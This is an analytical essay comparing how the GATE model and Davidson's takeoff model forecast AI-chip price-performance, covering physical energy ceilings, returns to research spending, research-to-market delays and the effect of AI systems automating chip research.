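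When Dennard scaling ended around 2008, annual growth in 32-bit FLOP per dollar dropped from 61% to 23%. Changes in number formats added another 28% a year, which brought growth for neural networks to about 51%, not far below the old rate. The periods don't match exactly, but one source of gains seems to have largely replaced another. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that chip research had hardly become harder.

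That conclusion could be misleading. Suppose every source of gains yields four doublings and then stops, and engineers find a new source every ten years. Price-performance then doubles every 2.5 years. An economist who fits GATE's equation to the total finds very little fishing-out and a high return, even though each source runs out completely. If the next source comes five years late, progress stops for five years, however much the industry spends.

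One defence of the high estimate is that the research equation is meant to describe total progress, whatever its source. Forecasters have announced the end of Moore's law many times, and each time the industry found another source of improvement, so the fishing-out exponent φ already includes the difficulty of finding the next one. This argument is fair, but it rests on very few cases. From 2006 to 2022 the industry made one large change of source, from shrinking transistors at constant power to specialised chips that use low-precision numbers, and one success is weak evidence about the next attempt.

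The return on research spending also depends on whose research produced the gains. Nvidia accounted for less than a tenth of the roughly $80 billion that the semiconductor industry spent on research in 2022, and its designers produced most of the gains from number formats and instructions. Process improvements come from the far larger budgets of chip manufacturers and equipment makers. If the cheap design gains run out first, the remaining gains will be expensive, and each additional research dollar will return less than the historical average.

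A return nearer GATE's 1.8 than Davidson's 5.2 therefore looks like the better guide for FLOP per dollar over the next few decades. It is also close to the figure for process gains alone, although that match is partly luck. The starting growth rate is doubtful for the same reason. At 27.5% a year, price-performance rises a hundredfold in 17 years. If chips improved only as fast as Dally's process gains, the same rise would take 50 years.

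## How far can price-performance rise before physical limits stop it?

Every operation in a conventional chip turns some electricity into heat, and there is a physical limit to how much engineers can reduce that heat. GATE therefore caps price-performance at 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times its 2025 value. Without the cap, price-performance in the hardware equation could keep rising as long as research spending continued.

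### From joules to dollars

Epoch AI calculated the ceiling on price-performance from the cost of electricity, using a procedure that Davidson had proposed. It starts from an estimate that the most efficient conventional chip could do about 5 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. It then assumes that the price of electricity falls from about ten cents per kilowatt-hour to one cent. A dollar would then buy 100 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, enough for 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI rounds this to 10²⁴ and spreads it over a ten-year chip life, which gives 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar.

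The calculation leaves out the price of the chip, so it applies to a future in which hardware is so cheap that electricity is the only cost left. Today the chip costs much more than the electricity. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the electricity for running a $30,000 H100 for five years at about $3,000.

H counts only a chip's purchase price, which could fall below the cost of the power the chip will use, so the energy bill doesn't strictly limit H. But the planner doesn't pay for electricity in GATE's equations for computation, so the ceiling on H has to substitute for that cost, which will matter more as chips get cheaper.

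### The most efficient conventional chip

The figure of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule also comes from Ho and colleagues. They studied CMOS chips, the kind in nearly every computer, which represent bits as electric charge and lose almost all of that charge's energy as heat when they switch. Ho and colleagues added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

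They gave each quantity a range, running from what they thought physics might allow to something closer to present engineering.

| Quantity | Range | Where the ends come from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's limit, plus a margin for reliability |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier; one with heavy overhead |
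| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | A tenfold improvement; today's value |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Smallest conceivable transistors; an industry forecast for 2037 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One per transistor switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Laboratory studies; an industry forecast |

Landauer's limit is the only law of physics in the table. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Erasure leaves a memory cell in the same state whatever it held before. This reduces disorder in the cell, so disorder in the surroundings must increase, which requires releasing heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A transistor operating near this minimum would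 lose its bit to random thermal motion, so Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times as much energy to hold a bit reliably.

Present chips are far from this limit. According to *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, a 2014 interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a simple logic gate of that time could use energy equal to a million times k × T, mostly because of its wires.

The figure of 30 switches comes from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors. In a working chip, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in any clock cycle. The figure of 3,000 comes from multiplying the transistor count by ten to include control circuits and counting every transistor as switching. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about this tenfold overhead.

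At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching the transistors takes 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP and charging the wires takes 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which together allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their result is lower because the larger of the two energies in each draw dominates the sum. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the true limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

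The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. If energy per operation grows with the square of the number's length in bits, the 4-bit limit is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in 21 years, around 2043. If the limit were five times higher or lower, the date would move to about 2050 or 2037.

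Ho and colleagues leave out leakage. In a chip like the H100, leakage would be about 520 watts with an older type of transistor, but it is about a hundredth of a watt with the type chipmakers now use.

Leaving out memory matters more. Ho and colleagues wanted an upper bound, so their wire term covers only wires inside the arithmetic circuits. By their figures, reading a bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, and the H100 can read 3 × 10¹² bytes a second. Reading at full speed therefore takes about 120 of the chip's 700 watts. Even if everything else on the chip used no energy, the H100 would be only about six times as efficient as it is now. Getting near a 207-fold gain therefore depends on moving memory closer to the arithmetic circuits or writing programs that read it less often.

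### Checking the steps

GATE's ceiling allows a far larger gain than the 207-fold rise in energy efficiency because Epoch AI's other assumptions multiply it. Cheaper electricity contributes a factor of 10, using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers a factor of 16, and ignoring the price of the chip a factor of 5. The factor of 5 arises because, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity lets an H100 do 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 5 × 10¹⁸ a year over ten years, while a dollar spent on the chip itself provides 10¹⁸ a year. Multiplying 207 by 10, 16 and 5 gives about 166,000, which is rounded down to 100,000.

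The factor of 16 is the hardest to defend, because GATE's starting value is the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, while the ceiling counts 4-bit operations. The same calculation at 16 bits gives a ceiling of 10²², ten times lower than the default. That may be slightly too low, because the square rule describes multiplier circuits, and the energy for moving data grows only in proportion to the number of bits. If all the energy grew that way, the 16-bit ceiling would be about 4 × 10²².

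An electricity price of one cent per kilowatt-hour is also optimistic. Ho and colleagues note that energy prices have fallen nowhere near as fast as hardware prices, and American industrial customers paid around ten cents in 2023.

The ten-year life conflicts with GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year, which implies an average life of about 3.3 years. Epoch AI took that rate from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Using a 3.3-year life instead of ten would raise the ceiling threefold, because H counts FLOP per year and the same dollar of electricity would be spread over fewer years.

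| Number format | Electricity per kilowatt-hour | Chip life | Ceiling, FLOP per year per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (GATE's default) | 1 cent | 10 years | 1.8 × 10²³, rounded to 10²³ |
| 4-bit | 10 cents | 10 years | 1.8 × 10²² |
| 16-bit | 1 cent | 10 years | 1.1 × 10²² |
| 16-bit | 1 cent | 3.3 years | 3.2 × 10²² |
| 16-bit | 10 cents | 3.3 years | 3.2 × 10²¹ |

The last two rows fit GATE's other settings best, so a default of around 10²² would be easier to justify than 10²³. Epoch AI allows a range of 10²¹ to 10²⁵, which covers every row.

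Epoch AI also concedes that something other than energy may stop progress first. Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, covers limits from energy, manufacturing, physical space, the effort of designing and verifying chips, and the algorithms themselves. *GATE* reprints a version of Markov's list but calculates its ceiling from energy alone. The most energy-efficient chip is also not necessarily the cheapest. Transistors switch slowly at 0.1 volts, so a buyer would need many more of them to get the same speed, and the price of hardware would matter again.

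### Slower from the first doubling

GATE multiplies the growth rate by a ceiling factor:

ceiling factor = log(H max ÷ H) ÷ log(H max ÷ 10¹⁸)

The factor that multiplies the growth rate is the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. With the default ceiling, five orders of magnitude remain in 2025. The first doubling of price-performance covers 0.3 of them, which lowers the factor to 0.94 and the growth rate from 27.5% to 25.8%. After a tenfold gain the factor is 0.8, and after a hundredfold gain it is 0.6. With a ceiling of 10²¹, the first doubling lowers the growth rate by a tenth.

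If research spending stays constant and there is no fishing-out, the time needed for a given gain is

years = −(ln(H max ÷ 10¹⁸) ÷ 27.5%) × ln(ceiling factor at the end)

For a hundredfold gain under the default ceiling, that is 41.9 × 0.51, or 21.4 years.

| Ceiling | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain | Growth per year at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 16.7 | 27.5% |
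| 10²⁵ | 9.0 | 19.7 | 19.6% |
| 10²³ (default) | 9.3 | 21.4 | 16.5% |
| 10²² | 9.6 | 23.2 | 13.8% |
| 10²¹ | 10.2 | 27.6 | 9.2% |

Varying the ceiling across Epoch AI's whole range changes the time to a tenfold gain by only 14 months, but the time to a hundredfold gain by almost eight years. Replacing 10²³ with 10²² adds less than two years, so the mismatch between 4-bit and 16-bit numbers has little effect on forecasts for the next two decades.

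Fishing-out makes the slowdown worse. With a flat budget and *GATE*'s φ of 0.0769, the default ceiling lengthens the wait for a hundredfold gain from 20 years to 26. Spending more barely helps, because at the hundredfold point the industry would have to spend 38 times the flat budget to cancel the ceiling factor. Cancelling fishing-out as well would take about 480 times the flat budget, or $48 trillion a year.

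No law of physics requires a limit five orders of magnitude away to slow hardware progress today. If a distant ceiling slows progress from the first doubling, the slowdown should already be visible in past data. Price-performance was about 200 times lower in 2006 than in 2025, if it doubled every 2.5 years. Had GATE's rule applied since 2006 with the same ceiling, the growth rate would have fallen by nearly a third by now. The GPU data instead show a roughly steady doubling time, and growing research budgets could have hidden only part of the decline.

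The longer record fits the rule better. The slowdown after 2008 in Davidson's data is somewhat larger than the rule would predict for a model started in 1970, but the end of Dennard scaling explains much of it without any ceiling. A factor that stayed close to 1 until the last two orders of magnitude before the ceiling would fit the GPU record better, and the hundredfold gain would again take about 17 years for any ceiling of 10²² or more.

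### Higher and lower ceilings

The *Takeoff speeds report* instead applies the limit to the return to hardware research in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The return falls to zero in equal steps, one for each order of magnitude of progress. If the limit is six orders of magnitude away and the return starts at 2, it falls to 1 after three. When cumulative research grows at a steady rate, this slows price-performance growth in the same proportion as GATE's ceiling factor does without fishing-out. Davidson liked the rule partly because it moves the return to chip research towards the much lower return that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy.

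Davidson reports that limits of 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar or higher hardly affect the model's results. That figure counts all the computation a dollar buys over a chip's life, so if a chip lasts ten years, as GATE assumes, the limit equals 10²⁴ FLOP per year per dollar. GATE's default limit is ten times lower, so it falls below the range that Davidson found to have little effect.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gives a much more pessimistic estimate. It attributes almost all GPU progress to smaller transistors and more processor cores. In its model, transistors reach their minimum size, around 0.7 nanometres, between 2027 and 2035, and GPUs peak at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. The H100 already reaches about 7 × 10¹³, so speed would rise only another 1.5-fold to 15-fold. This limit applies to the speed of one chip, so price-performance could still improve if manufacturers made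 the chip more cheaply or designers fitted it better to AI work.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, goes well beyond GATE's ceiling. It estimates that conventional chips can become about two orders of magnitude more energy efficient, but this reuses Epoch AI's 200-fold estimate and so isn't independent support for it. It then estimates the efficiency of chips that approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. At the limit, a joule can erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits, enough for 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about six orders of magnitude more than today's chips achieve per joule.

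The table converts these estimates to GATE's units, assuming a ten-year life and electricity at one cent. The GPU estimate instead assumes that a chip keeps the H100's price.

| Estimate | Ceiling, FLOP per year per dollar |
|---|---|
| Smallest transistors (Epoch AI) | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ to 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Conventional chips, 16-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 10²² |
| GATE's default | 10²³ |
| Lowest limit that hardly affects Davidson's results | 10²⁴ |
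| Landauer's limit, 8-bit (Forethought) | 10²⁷ |

Landauer's limit is about 25,000 times higher than the limit for conventional chips when both count 8-bit operations. Ho and colleagues assume that an operation switches hundreds of transistors, each using many times the minimum energy, and also charges wires. Forethought counts only the bits that logic forces a chip to erase. No known design comes close to erasing so few, so the Landauer figure of 10²⁷ is a poor guide to what research spending could buy in a model that runs to 2050.

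### Reversible, optical and analogue chips

GATE's ceiling applies only to conventional chips. Ho and colleagues list the technologies they excluded, and each would change a different part of the calculation.

Reversible computing would avoid Landauer's limit, because a reversible chip never erases information and can in principle run each step backwards to recover the energy instead of releasing it as heat. DeBenedictis told MIRI that many respected scientists think this is feasible but challenging, and that if they are right, computers could use arbitrarily little energy. But recovering the energy requires moving charge slowly, and Ho and colleagues say designers would have to rework their circuits substantially so that signals still arrive on time. Slower circuits also require more chips for the same amount of work. Reversible chips therefore make sense only once electricity costs more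 than hardware, and for an H100 electricity costs about a tenth as much as the hardware.

Optical links carry data as light, which avoids charging long wires. In Ho and colleagues' model, eliminating the energy used to charge wires would raise the limit only fourfold, to about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule, because transistors would still use energy to switch. The gain could be larger in practice, because real chips use a lot of energy moving data to and from memory, which the model leaves out.

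Analogue chips represent numbers as continuous quantities such as currents, and can multiply and add them without switching hundreds of transistors. Some designs do this inside the memory, which also avoids moving the data. Analogue results are less exact than digital ones, so the energy saving depends on how much accuracy a program needs and how often the chip has to convert its results back into digital form.

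Any of these could lift the ceiling, but they would need research of their own, and nobody can estimate the return on that research from the history of conventional chips. Davidson notes that progress in a new type of hardware might be faster than in the present one. GATE can represent such a switch only through a higher H max, which also raises the growth rate in every year after the first, long before the new hardware exists.

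### A separate cap on total computation

GATE also caps the world's computation at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year to account for the heat that computers give off. Unlike the ceiling on H, which limits how much computation a dollar buys, this cap applies however much the planner spends.

Epoch AI starts from the energy that the Earth radiates each year, about 5 × 10²⁴ joules, and assumes that computers could use 1% of that, or 5 × 10²² joules, without severe environmental effects. That is a hundred times what humanity uses now. Multiplying it by Ho and colleagues' estimate of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule gives about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year. An error in that estimate would shift both limits together.

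The cap takes effect gradually:

usable computation = Q ÷ (1 + Q ÷ cap)

Here Q is the computation that the world's chips could do in a year. The usable share of Q is 91% when Q is a tenth of the cap and 50% when Q equals the cap. The present stock of AI chips can do about 10²⁹ FLOP a year, which is so far below the cap that the formula currently makes almost no difference.

The cap would probably not matter before full automation either. GATE's training requirement of 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP is a small fraction of one year's cap, even if software never improves. Money is also likely to run out before compute reaches the cap. Even with price-performance at its ceiling of 10²³, enough chips to reach the cap would cost $2,000 trillion, about 18 times the world's current annual output. Running them would cost another $140 trillion a year in electricity at one cent a kilowatt-hour.

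The range around the cap is wide, though, from 8 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹. The low end assumes that computers use no more energy than humanity does today and that chips reach only a thirtieth of the expected efficiency. In that case, a year of all the world's computation would meet the training requirement only if software became about 40 times more efficient. GATE allows up to a 10,000-fold improvement.

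Forethought suggests that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times the energy the economy captures now, and that AI chips could use 10% to 30% of the total, several times what GATE allows. Solar panels in space could add about nine more orders of magnitude, and GATE's cap wouldn't apply to computers there because they would release their heat away from the Earth.

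## What happens when hardware research spending surges?

Chips are still far from their physical limits, so progress over the next decade or two depends mainly on how much the industry spends on research and how effective the extra spending is. In GATE, a tenfold rise in research spending raises price-performance growth only from 27.5% to 38% a year, because the model sets the duplication exponent λ at 0.14. This exponent combines several separate reasons why extra spending has diminishing returns.

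### Why ten times the money buys so little

A surge in research spending raises pay before it produces many new engineers. Few people can design a processor or develop a chip-making process, and training more takes years. According to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, about 53% of semiconductor companies already struggle to hire engineers who know advanced chip-design software. Companies also tend to hire the strongest candidates first, so people hired during a boom add less than those already there.

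Even if the industry could hire ten times as many equally good engineers, progress wouldn't be ten times as fast. Rival companies keep their work secret and often duplicate each other's work. Some steps also have to happen in order. Engineers can't test a chip until a factory has made it, and they can't fix its faults until they have tested it.

GATE's exponent of 0.14 on research spending is the product of 0.35, which accounts for rising research prices, and 0.4, which accounts for duplication and waiting. A tenfold budget buys 10^0.35, or 2.24, times as much research, so each unit costs 4.5 times as much as before. The additional research speeds up progress by a factor of 2.24^0.4, or 1.38.

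*GATE* cites no source for its exponent of 0.35. With that exponent, a 10% rise in pay attracts only about 5% more research, which is plausible for an overnight surge. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that US government research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers, and concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. If so, extra money buys only two-thirds to three-quarters of the additional research it appears to. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7, twice *GATE*'s, and a λ of 0.28.

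The exponent should also rise with time, because people can retrain. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that if governments and companies came to see AI as worth trillions of dollars, chip research could double every three to four years by drawing in able people from finance, physics and materials science. Papers on Covid-19 increased almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020, although Davidson doubts the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the established experts.

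In past surges, American defence research spending grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research spending, which started from a small base, grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966. Davidson settles on 17% a year for chip research spending after a similar change in attitudes. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes more than 13 years, which is enough time to train a generation of engineers.

### The chess program behind the 0.4

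The other exponent comes from the study of the chess engine Stockfish by Erdil and colleagues. They measured progress from 2013 to 2024 as software efficiency, meaning how much less computing time a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. They calculated this from gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, treating about 99 Elo points as equivalent to a doubling of computing speed. This gave them 255 measurements.

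They measured research input by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day on Fishtest, which checks proposed changes to the program. They then looked for the values of λ and φ that made the observed path of progress most likely, allowing for random jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network to judge positions.

The best-fit λ was 0.392, with a standard error of 0.079 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.55. Unlike chip data, the Stockfish data can separate λ from φ, because testing went up and down while efficiency mostly climbed. A test of whether research input mattered at all gave a p-value of 0.004. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, it predicted the rest only modestly better than a model with no research effect.

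Erdil and colleagues didn't correct for the possibility that causation also runs the other way. Developers may test more when they see promising ideas, which would make testing look more productive than it is, or when progress stalls, which would make it look less productive. They looked for a variable that would isolate the effect of testing but found none they trusted.

*GATE* describes the 0.4 estimate as the effect of human labour, but the Fishtest data behind it count experiments. The number of tests could rise because more developers contribute ideas or because more computers test the same developers' ideas. Multiplying the estimate by an exponent for the rising cost of skilled labour is therefore odd. Chess software is also a weak guide to chips, since a chess developer can test a change without building any hardware.

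The rest of the evidence in Erdil and colleagues is much less precise:

| Field | Estimate of λ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.39 | Standard error 0.08 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1.33 | Standard error 0.82 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.3 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 0.3 to 6.7 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 2.1 | 0.4 to 11 |
| Linear programming | 1.3 | 0.2 to 5.8 |

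The estimate for the American economy can't rule out a λ of zero because research and productivity rose almost in step. With a correlation of 0.974 between them, 67 years of data provide about as much information on λ as three independent observations. Each of the bottom four rows combines one measurement of progress with a starting assumption that λ is probably around 1. Their 90% ranges are not much narrower than that assumption's, so these rows provide little evidence against the Stockfish figure.

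Erdil and colleagues also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which found that extra research effort has fairly strong diminishing returns. That supports a λ well below 1, but not 0.14 in particular. For a surge lasting a decade, a value between 0.2 and 0.4 is easier to defend.

### What a surge does at each value

The table shows the effect of an overnight tenfold rise in spending, before chips have had time to improve.

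| λ | Basis | Growth of H per year | Doubling time | Budget increase needed to double the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | Bottom of GATE's range | 32% | 2.2 years | 66,000-fold |
| 0.14 | GATE's default | 38% | 1.8 years | 141-fold |
| 0.28 | Stockfish, with pay rising as Goolsbee's result suggests | 52% | 1.3 years | 12-fold |
| 0.4 | Stockfish, with no rise in pay | 69% | 1 year | 5.7-fold |
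| 1 | No duplication and no rise in pay | 275% | 3 months | 2-fold |

The choice of price exponent affects the growth estimate more than the statistical uncertainty in the Stockfish estimate does. With GATE's price exponent of 0.35, growth ranges from 33% to 43% across the Stockfish confidence interval. With the Stockfish estimate held at 0.4, growth ranges from 35% to 69% across GATE's range for the price exponent, 0.25 to 1.

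A λ of 1 can't be right for a sudden surge, because price-performance would then double every three months, and a chip takes longer than that to design.

### How long research takes to reach a data centre

GATE's equation leaves out the delay between research spending and better chips. The length of that delay depends on what the spending funds.

A new chip design traditionally takes 18 to 24 months, according to Huxiu. If an existing factory can make the chip, sales can begin fairly soon afterwards. If the chip needs a new factory, *GATE* estimates 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report* range from two to five years.

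A new manufacturing process takes longer still. TSMC announced in 2019 that it had started work on its 2-nanometre process, and it began volume production at the end of 2025. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a chip with light of very short wavelength, took over thirty years to go from the first printed patterns in the mid-1980s to volume production in 2019. A surge of money might have shortened that, but researchers had to develop a bright enough light source and precise enough mirrors before anyone could build a useful machine.

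Designers can turn money into better chips within two or three years, but their easiest gains, such as shorter number formats, are running out. The industry will therefore depend increasingly on research that takes longer to produce results.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes a delay between designing a chip and selling it. The default is one year, an average over improvements that existing factories can use and those that need new ones. Users can set it to zero, which suits pure design changes, or to 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a factory. Building might take longer during a rush to expand, because the makers of chip-factory machines would also need new factories. Once a chip is on sale, manufacturers still need months or years to make enough copies for it to provide a large share of the world's computation.

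The model also responds slowly because progress depends on the growth of cumulative research, and a faster-growing annual budget takes years to change a total built up over decades. The next table starts with annual spending of $80 billion and a cumulative total of $1.5 trillion, with annual spending growing 17% a year. It leaves out ceilings and the one-year delay. The last column applies the same spending growth to GATE's equation, using the defaults from *GATE*.

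| Years after spending speeds up | Annual spending | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of H, Davidson's return of 5.2 | Growth of H, GATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 billion | 5.3% | 28% | 27.5% |
| 5 | $187 billion | 8.8% | 46% | 28% |
| 10 | $440 billion | 12% | 63% | 28% |
| 20 | $2.4 trillion | 16% | 82% | 29% |

In Davidson's calculation, price-performance growth eventually reaches 88% a year, but takes more than ten years to get close. In GATE, growth barely changes because the H term cancels most of the effect of the extra money. After ten years, price-performance is 95 times its starting value in Davidson's calculation and 16 times in GATE.

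The two equations differ only in their exponents. Davidson's simple version, in which price-performance rises with cumulative research, is GATE's equation with a λ of 1 and a φ of 0.19. Davidson can also allow for duplicated work by raising each year's research input to a power below 1 before adding it to the total. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that stronger duplication further slows the response to a surge. It also warns that the model may be too conservative because it represents a surge only as faster growth in spending, never as a sudden jump.

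### A four-year delay, worked through

The table assumes that research spending rises tenfold overnight and stays there, and that new research takes four years to affect the chips on sale. Four years is about the time needed to design a chip and then build a factory for it. The calculation uses GATE's equation with a φ of 0.0769 and no ceiling.

| Case | Gain in H after 5 years | Gain in H after 10 years |
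|---|---|---|
| No surge | 3.7-fold | 12-fold |
| Surge, λ = 0.14, no delay | 5.9-fold | 28-fold |
| Surge, λ = 0.14, four-year delay | 4.1-fold | 20-fold |
| Surge, λ = 0.4, no delay | 21-fold | 255-fold |
| Surge, λ = 0.4, four-year delay | 5.4-fold | 82-fold |

With GATE's default λ, chips are 10% better after five years than they would have been without the surge. If there were no delay, they would be 59% better.

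GATE's low λ partly makes up for its lack of a delay. Over five years, GATE's λ of 0.14 with no delay gives a 5.9-fold gain, close to the 5.4-fold gain from a λ of 0.4 with a four-year delay. Over ten years, GATE's combination gives a 28-fold gain and the other gives 82-fold. Realistic results at both dates require a higher λ and an explicit delay.

### When better chips do the research

So far the extra research has come from extra money. If AI systems could do the work of chip engineers, better chips would also increase research, because the same budget would run more AI engineers.

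Suppose a laboratory spends a fixed sum each year on computers that run AI engineers, nobody duplicates anyone's work, and the first doubling of cumulative research takes a year. With a return to research of 1.8, that doubling raises price-performance by a factor of 2^1.8, or about 3.5, so the same budget runs 3.5 times as many AI engineers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about seven months. With a return of 0.8, close to the Stockfish estimate, the workforce grows 1.7-fold, and the next doubling takes about 14 months. Progress accelerates when the return is above 1, because the workforce then grows faster than the work each doubling requires.

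The *Takeoff speeds report* derives this condition for AI software, where a better algorithm immediately lets every existing chip run more AI researchers. Duplicated work doesn't change the threshold if the modeller keeps the return that the historical data imply, but it greatly affects the speed. The next table assumes that research input rises in exact proportion to price-performance from today, with no ceiling or delay.

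| λ | φ | Rise in the growth rate with each doubling of H | Years until H becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.0769 | 4% | 58 |
| 0.4 | 0.0769 | 25% | 11 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 75% | 4.5 |

Using AI engineers would raise pay much less than hiring human ones does, so λ would probably move from the value in the top row towards the one in the middle row. Growth could then accelerate in a fifth of the time it takes under GATE's default.

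Price-performance can't really become infinite, because even without a physical ceiling, the delay between research and sale is enough to prevent it. If research takes four years to reach the market, the chips on sale today depend on the finite number of AI engineers that the laboratory could afford four years ago. With a λ of 0.4 and a four-year delay, price-performance after 11 years would be about 37 times its starting value and growing 47% a year, which is fast but not explosive.

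GATE doesn't represent AI engineers directly. It measures research in dollars, so a dollar buys the same amount of research in 2040 as in 2025, even if a dollar can run a hundred times as many AI engineers by then. Better chips lead to more research only if the planner chooses a bigger research budget.

The Full Takeoff Model represents research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by AI systems, with AI doing more of them as training runs grow. Better chips raise research input by enabling AI to do more of the tasks and by letting laboratories run more copies. In the version without bottlenecks, the *Takeoff speeds report* finds that automation becomes a significant cause of hardware progress, compared with rising human investment, once AI can do about a quarter of cognitive tasks. By the time AI can do all of them, price-performance could double in months.

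Partial automation has a smaller effect. If AI takes over half of the tasks in chip research and the engineers move to the rest, each remaining task gets twice as many people. With a λ of 0.4 and no rise in pay, growth goes from 27.5% to 36% a year. Automating nine-tenths of the tasks puts ten times as many people on each remaining task, which raises growth to 69%, the same as a tenfold surge in research. This assumes that AI does ten times as much work on the tasks it takes over, and that adding engineers to the remaining tasks always helps.

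### What AI can do in chip design in late 2026

Huxiu reports that AI systems already help design, check and optimise circuits, and that they are cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to under a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom and sent to the factory in about nine months. It is unclear how much of the time saving came from AI, since a chip with one narrow purpose is easier to design than a general one and Broadcom has long experience of making such chips.

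Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip-design software, all offer AI agents, but older tools still check the agents' work (Downing 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). Synopsys announced seven specialised agents in September and expected to make them generally available by the end of the year (Downing 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). In October it agreed with OpenAI to build a model that operates chip-design software (Uko 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*).

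Independent tests show that these systems are far from replacing engineers. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) gave six AI agents 33 design tasks, each running from a written specification to a physical layout. Only 25% of the digital designs and 35% of the analogue ones passed checks on function, timing and manufacturability, about 110 of 396 attempts in total. The successful designs improved a great deal on their starting points. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of how one stage affected another, threw away versions that worked, or couldn't repair faults the tools had already found.

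A 28% pass rate is more useful than it sounds if the results are easy to check, because a company can run many attempts and keep the best. But the tasks are much smaller than designing a whole AI processor, and errors accumulate over a longer project. Huxiu also notes that companies keep most real chip designs private, so AI developers have little training material.

### Experiments, tools and factories

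Design is only part of chip research. If AI cuts the design of a chip from 21 months to nine but the factory still takes 23 months to build, the total time falls from 44 months to 32, about a quarter. Building the factory would then take up most of that time, and further gains in design could save at most nine more months.

Research on manufacturing is harder to speed up, because engineers learn by making wafers and measuring them. A wafer takes around three months to go through the hundreds of sequential steps in a leading factory. A million AI engineers could plan better experiments, but each experiment would still take months and use machines that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and are also needed for commercial production. The *Takeoff speeds report* says that the simulation in Davidson's model also leaves out a similar constraint on software, the limits that computational experiments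 impose on AI research.

Better planning and simulation could reduce the number of experiments, but nobody knows by how much. As a rough guide to the limit that fixed equipment imposes, unlimited cognitive labour in Davidson's growth model raises the output of the whole economy only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same. If chip research behaved the same way, unlimited AI engineers would multiply research input by four, and with a λ of 0.4, price-performance would grow 48% a year instead of 27.5%. Going faster would require more laboratories, machines and test factories, which the industry would have to build while expanding production.

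## How do the models divide money between research, factories and chips?

Money spent on chip research can't also be spent on chips, the factories that make them, or anything else people want. In GATE, a planner chooses the mix of spending that makes people best off. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the user sets how fast each budget grows.

### The planner's yearly budget

Each year GATE's planner divides world output, which starts at $110 trillion, among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides existing chips' computation between training AI, which widens the range of tasks it can do, and running AI to get work done now.

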